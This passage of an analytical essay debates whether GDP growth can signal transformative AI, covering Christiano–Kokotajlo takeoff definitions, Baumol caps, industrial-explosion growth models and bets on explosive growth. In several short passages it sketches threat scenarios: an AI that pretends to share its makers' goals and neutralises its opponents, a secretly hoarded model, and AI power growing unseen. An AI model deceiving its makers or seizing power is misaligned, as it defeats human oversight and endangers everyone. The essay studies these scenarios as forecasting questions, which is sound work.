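In a cold war between superpowers, the best AI might not be for sale, so growth could stay slow even though the technology to speed it up existed. Christiano gave this only about a 5% chance, because a country that kept its AI out of the economy would need an enormous lead to stay ahead of one that used AI to grow. Another commenter replied that growth would help the second country only if money could buy faster AI progress. It would help little if the best researchers wouldn't change sides and nobody would sell chips. Such bottlenecks would make hoarding AI more practical, but they would also slow the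 hoarder's research.

AI might improve research tools so quickly that each generation became obsolete before the economy had absorbed it. If a new generation arrived every year and took five years to affect GDP, laboratories would have the sixth generation by the time the first showed up in the statistics, and any of the later ones might be dangerous.

Christiano objected that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so firms can put each generation to use before a substantially better one exists. Reed (2026) raises a separate objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence. If Reed is right, a laboratory could develop several generations in quick succession without producing one better than people at politics or war.

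*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In a retelling by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, a company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones. The weaker models replace many office workers and set off a stock market boom and large protests, which the narrator calls "just a sideshow". By the time ten officials and executives meet to decide whether to shut down the strongest model, 300,000 copies of it are doing research at 50 times human speed, and the public has only just learned that it exists. The scenario illustrates the mechanism, but it is fiction and can't show that events would happen in this order.

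### Two scenarios in which takeoff and growth come apart

Kokotajlo also objects to using GWP to measure takeoff speed. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return includes smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, many competing projects, and a world already becoming strange. He admits that this definition is vague, but prefers it to a precise definition of the wrong thing.

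Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which his definition of takeoff speed conflicts with Christiano's. In one, firms take years to deploy each new technology. Weak AI systems make large profits, several companies compete, minor disasters occur and everyone is worried, so takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. Then someone builds an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals, and it neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have spread far enough to affect GWP. Soon afterwards, research speeds up enormously. World growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition.

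In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build one huge system. It reaches human level with little warning, at a cost of $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is poor at handling objects but very good at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. Because it is expensive and still restricted in what it may do, the economy speeds up only gradually. GWP doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though hardly anyone saw the danger coming.

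In both scenarios, growth accelerates only after the point of no return. GDP figures would therefore arrive too late to serve as a warning, whichever definition of takeoff people used. A Baumol cap would make this worse, since growth might never accelerate. However, the scenarios require only a long delay between inventing a technology and using it widely, not a cap.

Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than GWP. Investors can respond to profits they expect years from now, whereas GDP measures only what has already been produced. But share prices would reflect little about a system its owner had kept secret.

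### European expansion before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, he writes, they directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World economic growth had barely begun to accelerate by then. *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article in The Economist, puts average world growth at 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, and 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century. In Kokotajlo's view, it was unclear in the year 1000 which part of the world would dominate, but by 1700 non-Europeans could do little to change the outcome.

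That overstates how much was settled. In 1700, Native Americans still held most of the interior of North America, and the Mughal Empire in India was near its greatest extent. Britain conquered most of India after 1757 and did not defeat China until 1842, when it had steam-powered gunboats. Spain's conquests in the Americas fit the argument better. Spain had overthrown the Aztec and Inca empires by the 1530s, although epidemics were a large part of the reason.

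Christiano objected that world output is the wrong comparison, because growth in the leading countries was already unusual well before 1700. He used population figures, which are more reliable than output estimates for this period and a reasonable substitute for them when incomes changed slowly.

| Period | Annual population growth, Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
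| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even population growth of 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product, but thought most of his argument still held. By his figures for world output, an observer could not have said that growth was entering a new phase until 1700, after the point of no return had passed. Christiano responded by imagining the same history at modern speed. In his scenario, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and events become plainly strange during the second doubling, before most observers are sure that anything has changed. Christiano wouldn't find this surprising, so he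 wasn't sure that he and Kokotajlo disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the historical precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

He may have conceded too much. Britain is the best example for Christiano, but Spain conquered far more territory before 1700, and its population grew only slightly faster from 1500 to 1700 than it had before. Spain's example suggests that a country can make enormous conquests without first having a boom at home. It is weaker evidence about a Baumol cap, because growth before 1700 was slow everywhere for reasons that had little to do with stagnant services. It also leaves open whether a modern power could turn a narrow lead into domination in the same way.

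### How likely an early point of no return is

Kokotajlo's argument shows only that a point of no return could come before growth accelerates. How likely this is depends on capabilities and delays that nobody has measured. Having several possible routes to that point raises the chance that at least one will work, but by less than it seems, because many of them assume that AI will become politically formidable while it is still economically minor.

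Christiano roughly estimated a chance of about 25% for a fast takeoff and 10% for AI letting a small group take over the world before it meaningfully sped up the economy. In addition to his 5% for hoarding, he gave a 5% chance that large numbers of people would gain access to weapons of mass destruction before growth accelerated. If these four events were independent and each led to an early point of no return, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 40%. Christiano accepts neither assumption, and said he had made the numbers up on the spot. But a risk well below 40% would still be a strong reason not to wait for GDP to accelerate.

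In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo went further, saying that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before GDP accelerates. On Christiano's view, human-level AI in 2030 would imply that the world economy doubles between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. The first doubling alone would take growth of about 19% a year, and nothing like that has happened. The lack of acceleration could mean that human-level AI is further off, which was Christiano and Cotra's main interpretation, or that takeoff will be fast, which was Kokotajlo's.

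*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual medium-run forecast of 2%. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI capability can advance before GDP accelerates, but the forecasts don't show whether that capability would be enough to take power from anyone.

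Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect something close to the opposite of Kokotajlo's order. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast, they predicted that the economy would eventually double every year or two, but thought AI was unlikely to improve itself in a sudden explosion. They argued that transformative AI would need more hardware and many complementary innovations. If so, the most capable systems would depend on an economy that AI had already begun to change, and it would be hard for AI to become decisive while GDP was still growing normally. Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in this view because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

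Kokotajlo's recent proposals suggest that governments could partly choose whether GDP accelerates before the decisive events. His Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, verify that both sides comply, and spread the benefits widely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that GDP might double every year even during this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview also lists smaller measures, including a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Such a rule would push AI into the economy sooner and delay the next generation of models, so growth would be more likely to accelerate while people could still change course.

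## The view that automated industry can grow without the slow sectors

Armies and computing centres need a great deal of industry, though an AI that took power by persuasion might need little. The third position holds that industry could expand explosively even if schools, hospitals and hairdressers never became more productive. A steel mill uses ore, coal, electricity, machines and workers, and only the workers need haircuts, schools and housing. If robots and AI did the workers' jobs, the industries that produce steel, machines, chips and power could keep supplying one another without being limited by the slow sectors. They would form a closed production loop, a group of industries that makes nearly all the inputs it needs to expand.

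In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that machines have taken over many tasks but have so far always needed people to work alongside them, so a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers. They expect industrial output to double every few years, or even every few months, once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work.

Proponents of this view mean physical expansion, which they explicitly distinguish from GDP growth. Farming employed a large share of Americans in 1900 and now contributes less than 1% of GDP, although farms produce far more food. Industry's share of GDP could shrink in the same way while its output multiplied. A Baumol cap on GDP is therefore no objection to their argument unless the expansion itself depends on slow work.

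### What it takes to close the loop

A group of industries can outgrow the rest of the economy if it needs nothing scarce from outside the group. Each industry buys from particular other industries, so a country that makes ten times as much steel doesn't need ten times as many divorce lawyers. A common rule of thumb is that automating a share x of the economy can raise output at most 1/(1 − x) times, so automating 80% of it gives at most a fivefold gain. That rule assumes that all sectors have to grow in step.

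Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990) states that growth can continue forever, even without new technology, if producers can make a "core" of capital goods with constant returns to scale and without direct or indirect use of inputs that cannot be accumulated. Rebelo's example of such an input was land; in the argument about AI, it is human labour. The condition is demanding because it rules out indirect use. The goods made by a robot factory with no employees are still outside the core if its supplier's supplier relies on human inspectors.

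Industries depend on one another so much that the loop would be hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Almost every product depends, directly or through a few suppliers, on steel, concrete and copper wire, which in turn depend on hundreds of other products. A self-sufficient loop would therefore probably have to contain most of a large country's heavy industry. A single robot factory could not copy itself in isolation, but the loop could still leave out hospitals and restaurants. It could also buy a few hard-to-make products, such as chips, for as long as outside suppliers could keep up.

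### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching them through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, or about tenfold in total.

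These workers would need homes and schools, so industry would still depend on the slow sectors. Factories would also compete with hospitals and restaurants for staff.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot would need to copy itself, because factories and machines would make one another's parts and reproduce only as a whole. To estimate how quickly this could happen, Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

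The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things atom by atom. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots could multiply. This stage is much more speculative than the second, but the argument about a Baumol cap doesn't depend on it, because even industry that doubled every two years would grow much faster than a GDP growing 3% a year.

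The estimate for the second stage is crude because American manufacturing includes bakeries and clothing factories, which the loop doesn't need, and leaves out mines and power stations, which it does need. A better estimate would have to track what each industry buys from the others.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. Suppose that making a machine takes a tonne of steel and the use of another machine for a year, and that making a tonne of steel also takes the use of a machine for a year. Nothing wears out. An economy with 100 machines grows fastest by using 50 to make steel and 50 to make new machines. It then produces machines at a rate of 50 a year, so its von Neumann growth rate is 0.5 a year. With continuous compounding, the stock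 of machines doubles about every 17 months.

Now suppose a person has to inspect every new machine, and there are only enough inspectors for 200 machines a year. The economy grows exponentially until it has 400 machines, which takes less than three years. After that it can add only 200 a year, however many machines it has. A shortage of haircuts, however severe, would not affect growth, but one slow task that machine production depends on is enough to stop growth from being exponential.

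With many industries, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here, x lists how much each industry produces. A records the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment and buildings it needs in place. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries satisfies all the equations with nothing left over for consumption. Because the mix can change, an industry that contributes nothing to the others drops out of the mix.

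### How fast American industry could reproduce itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies this method to the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do and control robots, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

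The calculation covers 398 sectors and adds two more, for robots and computing. Every industry has to buy robots and computing in proportion to what it now spends on labour. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so at $30 an hour it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is much less certain, because estimates of how much would match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. In the central case, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers.

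| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, at emergency utilisation | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and twice the capital needed for mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with a typical allowance for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

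Emergency utilisation is the rate at which manufacturers told the Census Bureau they could run their plants in a national emergency. Running plants for longer affects growth more than the cost of robots does, since even free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would still double in a little over two years at current utilisation.

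These rates are far outside experience. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* compares them with two of the highest modern figures: South Korea's capital stock grew about 13% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007. Binder argues that growth is slower today because there is little point in building more factories when nobody would be available to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

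The 2017 tables also include many costs that exist only because people do the work, such as a mining company's spending on staff lunches, managers' offices and payroll software. Without such costs, the growth rate reaches 0.88 a year even with construction delays. Older production methods might allow even faster growth. The Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers saved labour by using more machinery for each unit of output. If robots made labour cheap again, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment could be a better investment than a modern one. Combining several changes of this kind gives doubling times of four to eight months, but that range relies on much looser assumptions than the original estimate.

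Mines and oil fields would deteriorate as the economy grew. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900, so miners have to process more rock to get the same amount of metal. But mining is such a small part of the economy that doubling or tripling the capital it needs for the main metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

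Oil is a more serious constraint. Doubling the world's capital stock might take 700 billion to 1 trillion of the 1.5 trillion barrels that remain, so a fivefold expansion couldn't rely on oil. Binder estimates that an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, the last part of his series, examines how much energy technology could improve. The limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. This is about a year for today's large solar installations and might be about ten days for light, short-lived panels. Oil depletion therefore looks more likely to slow the loop than to stop it.

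### If some work resists automation

The argument so far depends on robots and AI being able to do all the work inside the loop. Binder acknowledges that current systems are not close to this. The requirement is weaker than automating the whole economy, because AI would not have to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, but it still includes the construction, mining, machining and repair work that has been hardest for machines.

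Growth theorists draw the same distinction between work the loop needs and work it doesn't. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue unhindered without it, and supplementary otherwise. In his model, AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. As computing expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and economic growth then follows growth in computing. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, and this could easily include hairdressing.

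Bara objects that some physical tasks may be bottlenecks too. If even one of them is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is.

Binder replies that a few missing tasks would matter less than it seems, because people freed from the other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then.

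The growth of automated industry depends more on how many people can do the remaining tasks than on how many tasks remain. If most people can learn those tasks, displaced workers can move into them. In the economy of machines and steel, everyone who lost a job could become an inspector. This works much less well for specialised work such as building ASML's machines, which millions of former welders couldn't learn quickly.

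Automating 19 tasks out of 20 may also take a long time, between 75 and 175 years at the rates that Jones and Tonetti estimated. AI that could learn almost any job might get there much faster, but input-output tables can't show whether such AI is coming soon. Vasco Grilo made this criticism when he reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). He thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

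### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the American economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the transition to it with a simplified table of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides each year how much of every industry's output to invest and where, but can't increase investment by cutting consumption of any good below its present level.

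Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because those industries are small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Energy output would double in 2.4 years at emergency utilisation if new plants could start work immediately. With realistic construction delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling takes four to five years. The second takes a little over two more years, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs.

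Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb more. Tearing down offices and shopping centres for their materials saves a few months at most. If people invested only 20% of output, roughly what Americans invest now, energy output would still double in less than six years, not counting construction delays.

The planner has large advantages over a real government or market, because it knows from the first day that full automation works and never builds the wrong factory. But it starts with the economy of 2017, and companies would probably have built many more robots and data centres by the time AI could do all this work.

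A table with 71 sectors can also hide bottlenecks. It groups advanced chips with all other electronics, so the model treats a factory that makes thermostats as part of the capacity for making AI processors. Binder points out that the robots and chips needed to automate production are a small fraction of total output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. But inputs that make up a small share of output can still cause long delays. Investors can make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories at once, if suppliers can equip them all. If the equipment makers can only double their output every four years, the loop can't keep doubling every year unless it needs fewer chips per unit of output. The table of 398 sectors doesn't remove this problem, because it records what industries bought in 2017, not how quickly their suppliers could expand.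 How tight these limits are depends on the supply of chips, power and robots.

### How long a small loop could stay hidden in GDP

The transition model changes the whole economy at once. A simpler model in the same series asks what happens if investors build a separate automated sector and leave everything else alone. Let K be the capital in that sector and Y the output of the old economy, which stays constant. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes and so grows at the rate g. Investors also add a fraction f of the old economy's output every year. Then

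dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Let k be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The automated sector matches the old economy when K = kY, which happens after

t = ln(1 + gk/f)/g

If g is 0.6, k is 3 and investors put in only 0.1% of the old economy's output each year, the automated sector reaches 5% of that output after about 7.5 years and 100% after about 12.5. The table is calculated on the assumption that prices stay constant and statisticians count everything the sector makes.

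| Year | Automated sector's output, as a share of the old economy's | Growth it adds to total GDP in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
| 12 | 74% | 24% |

For the first five years, the sector would be nearly impossible to find in GDP figures. In less than seven years, it would produce 3% as much as the rest of the economy, a share comparable to American military spending. It would still add less than two percentage points to annual growth at that point, which an observer might attribute to an ordinary boom, but three years later the sector would be obvious.

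So a closed loop can become strategically important while GDP growth looks normal, but only for a few years. Investing more shortens this period less than proportionally. If investors put in 13% of output instead of 0.1%, the sector would catch up with the old economy after 4.5 years instead of 12.5. The growth rate matters more when the initial investment is small. With a growth rate g of 0.3 and investment still at 0.1%, catching up would take about 23 years.

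The value of 3 for k comes from today's economy, which has a lot of capital in housing and offices. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 0.6 units a year for each unit of capital, so its k can't be above about 1.7. With k at 1.7, the sector reaches 5% after 6.5 years and 100% after 11.5.

A more important weakness is that the model lets the loop start at any size. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, and one advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion or more. A sector this small would have to buy chips and specialised machinery from the old economy for its first several years, so its growth would depend on those suppliers. It would become a closed loop only after it was large, which makes a long period of hidden growth less plausible than the formula implies.

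### Prices, and who would want the output

The table also assumes constant prices, although machines that make machines would become very cheap. Binder doesn't try to convert his estimates into GDP for this reason. Rebelo's model gives some idea of what would happen. Part of the economy's capital, Z, produces more capital, and the rest produces consumer goods together with a factor T whose quantity is fixed:

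C = B(φZ)^α × T^(1−α)

C is consumption, φ is the fraction of capital that produces consumer goods, B is a constant, and α measures how much consumption depends on capital. If T stands for hours of human attention, this is an economy with fast-growing industry and slow-growing services. When capital grows at a steady rate, consumption grows at α times that rate. Capital gets cheaper relative to consumer goods, just fast enough to keep investment's share of spending constant.

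Suppose that capital grows 60% a year, α is 0.05, and investment accounts for a fifth of spending. Consumption then grows 3% a year. If statisticians measured all output by the amount of consumer goods it could buy, GDP would also grow 3% a year and would not show the industrial explosion. BEA instead gives investment goods their own price indexes. If those indexes accurately tracked the falling prices of investment goods, GDP would grow about 14% a year. In this model, a closed loop's growth can't stay out of GDP indefinitely unless statisticians mismeasure its prices.

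The share of spending stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and the fixed factor is 1. If the elasticity were lower, the share would fall, and GDP could stay capped while the number of machines kept doubling. But people who only wanted to consume more would then lose interest in buying machines, and the loop would stop expanding.

So a permanently hidden explosion requires someone who wants machines for some other reason. The same question of who would want the output arises for any economy that doubles every year, since it is hard to see who would buy a new car every other day. Ordinary consumption could absorb several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, he expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output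 to keep up with their rivals. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one reinvested only half, the other would have more than twice its output after two years.

Rivalry gives governments a strong reason to build such a loop, but they might agree to restrain it or decide that they already have enough weapons. Binder thinks restraint would be unstable because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer, and other countries would have to stop it from importing or developing them. That seems plausible if the technology is cheap and easy to copy, but less so if a handful of companies control the chips.

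A government that wanted weapons could keep its automated production loop running long after consumer demand had faded. Its output might also be easier to miss in GDP than any other owner's, because GDP usually counts government output at cost, and a state-owned loop would pay no wages and buy little from outside, however many drones it produced.

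## The view that GDP is still the best yardstick

Despite gaps like this, many forecasters and some company leaders use GDP growth to measure how far AI has transformed the world. They want a number that both sides of an argument can check, and they expect that AI able to do most human work would soon have a visible effect on the economy.

### Definitions based on growth

Christiano proposed his test in 2018 to pin down a disagreement about the years just before very powerful AI. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then, while some people expected the world to still look much as it did in 2018. He thought world output was a good indicator of this transformation and of other effects, including large military advantages. His test for a slow takeoff was therefore whether world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He also expected an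 eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

"Slow" is a relative term here. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the figures are:

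| Year | AI output (human output = 100) | Total output | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this is a slow takeoff. If AI output rose tenfold every year instead, total output would grow only about 12% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast. Neither case has a Baumol effect, because with perfect substitutes no slow task holds back growth.

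In forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra defined it as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, during which world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. A tenfold acceleration today would raise growth from 2 to 3% a year to 20 to 30%. She added the condition that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

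Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether growth economics gave any reason to dismiss those figures as too high. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from there to 3%, and a simple curve fitted to the long record reaches infinite output by 2047. American income per head, however, has grown at a steady 2%, which suggests that explosive growth is not coming. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

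*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, tightens the definition of explosive growth. Gross world product must exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Statistical agencies must also measure output at least as well as those in rich countries do today, including in how they account for new products.

Company leaders have set lower bars for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists this benchmark alongside another economic definition, $100 billion in profits. The profit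 target is much easier to meet, since a company could earn the money from a single popular product.

### The case for GDP

An AI company can choose which demonstrations to publish and can train its models on questions like those in a benchmark. It has much less control over GDP, because other people have to buy the work and an outside agency adds up the results. GDP also reflects whether a capability still works when paperwork is missing, equipment is broken and customers are impatient.

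The Baumol effect makes GDP growth a stricter test of AI capability. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, even infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to GDP, so AI that excels at only one thing couldn't keep an economy growing at 10% a year. Sustained growth at that rate would be good evidence that AI was doing a wide range of work well.

An investment boom can make GDP misleading for a while, because GDP includes spending on a data centre before anyone knows whether its services are worth having. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has reached about 2% of American GDP a year, according to Fortune (2026). Nadella made the same point when he said that growth couldn't come only from the supply side. But a building boom can't produce 10% growth for long unless there is demand for the data centres' services.

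Christiano also argues that growth can serve as a warning sign because, before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that should have almost as large an effect. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. In their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain 95% of the ideas behind an invention and have almost none of its impact. For example, a year before Bitcoin existed, no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of the transactions that Bitcoin later handled. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year or below until AI killed everyone.

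Events since then have partly supported both views. Companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from imperfect AI, much as Christiano's argument would suggest, but American economic growth has remained ordinary.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations that support Christiano's side. In its model, GATE, world growth reaches 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, even after adjustments for cautious investors and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. If the model is right, GDP would accelerate well before full automation. Jones and Tonetti describe seven decades of automation without a lasting acceleration, which is a reason for caution, although a similar change within a few years could affect GDP figures very differently.

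### Bets on growth

People who disagree about AI often use GDP to settle bets, because both sides can accept the result. The last column of the table shows the probability at which the side betting on dramatic change would break even.

| Bettors (for and against dramatic change) | Condition | Deadline | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen; Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | American real GDP per head at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier | End of 2033 | 20% |
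| Matthew Barnett; Ted Sanders | GWP or world primary energy use above 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 20% |
| Matthew Barnett; Bryan Caplan | GWP above 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky; Bryan Caplan | GWP at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it | End of 2044 | 17% |

The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) show how much work it takes to make GDP unambiguous. They specify a particular BEA series, exclude rebounds from recessions, and provide for an arbitrator if BEA abandons the series. They also count only human beings toward the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000. His argument is about physical expansion, so under a Baumol cap he could lose the bet even if he is right about factories.

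Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both of Barnett's bets. If automated industry doubled the world's energy use in a year while slow-growing services held gross world product growth to 3%, Barnett would win his bet with Sanders but lose his bet with Caplan.

Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, deals with hidden production differently. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He would count things that autonomous AI systems were building in space for their own reasons, even if no statistical agency did. This lets the bet cover more of the outcomes that matter, but it gives up the public number that makes GDP attractive, and Caplan is both a bettor and the judge.

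Bets are also a poor way to find out whether people expect a catastrophe. Someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects ordinary growth followed by extinction has no reason to bet on fast growth, and couldn't collect on a bet that the world would end.

### What GDP misses

Some of what GDP misses shows up in it later. Nadella recalled that before multinational companies had email and spreadsheets, they prepared forecasts by fax. Somebody turned the faxes into a memo, and other people entered the numbers. A spreadsheet helps only once the company changes this process, and he expects the same difficulty with AI. Until companies make those changes, the capability exists but has little effect on output.

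Laws can prolong the delay indefinitely. Yudkowsky points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day and that most of the remaining time goes on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients received it. Likewise, if the law forbids people to build houses, AI won't be allowed to build them either. Caplan agrees about the obstacles, and asks how world output could leap in a year when assembling building permits takes a decade. Slow growth is consistent with both Caplan's conclusion that AI won't transform the world soon and Yudkowsky's that its power could grow unseen until it could get around the rules.

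Some technology is never sold. Suppose a company's AI takes a week to design a chip that would have taken engineers two years, and the company uses both the AI and the chip only in its own data centres. GDP then includes the company's spending but not its lead over competitors.

Military improvements can be missing from GDP because statisticians value government output at cost. If new software doubled the share of drones that hit their targets but cost the same as the old software, an army might become far more dangerous with no change in GDP.

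Changes in work done inside firms are also hard to see in GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. The letters typists produced were intermediate inputs, so the change could affect GDP only by making final products cheaper or better. A count of the typists firms employed would have shown it directly.

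GDP can fall even when free or cheap products make people better off. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer, GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. A commenter on John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* imagined a pill that gave everyone thirty more healthy years. If it sold at a very low price, much of the health industry would collapse, and the statistics might show a recession. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tried to count some of the benefits GDP misses with a measure called GDP-B, for which they ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up particular products.

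Some of these omissions matter more than others for judging power. Free services mostly affect how well off people are. The delays and laws that keep AI out of the civilian economy may also limit what it can do to anyone. The most serious omissions are unsold technology and military use, because a government or company can exploit an advantage in either while GDP stays on trend.

Cotra's condition that people use AI wherever it is profitable removes the problems of slow adoption and of AI that its owner refuses to sell. Whether it also removes legal barriers depends on whether "profitable" means profitable under existing law, since a banned use isn't profitable to a company that would have to pay the fine. The condition doesn't help with measuring military improvements or free services.

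Assuming complete adoption does not help with a Baumol cap. If slow services held growth to 3% however widely people used AI, no AI would be transformative by Cotra's definition, even one that could defeat every army in the world. The assumption also creates a measurement problem, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown with complete adoption. Someone has to estimate it with a model, and the two sides of an argument may not accept the same one.

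### Cheap goods and the growth index

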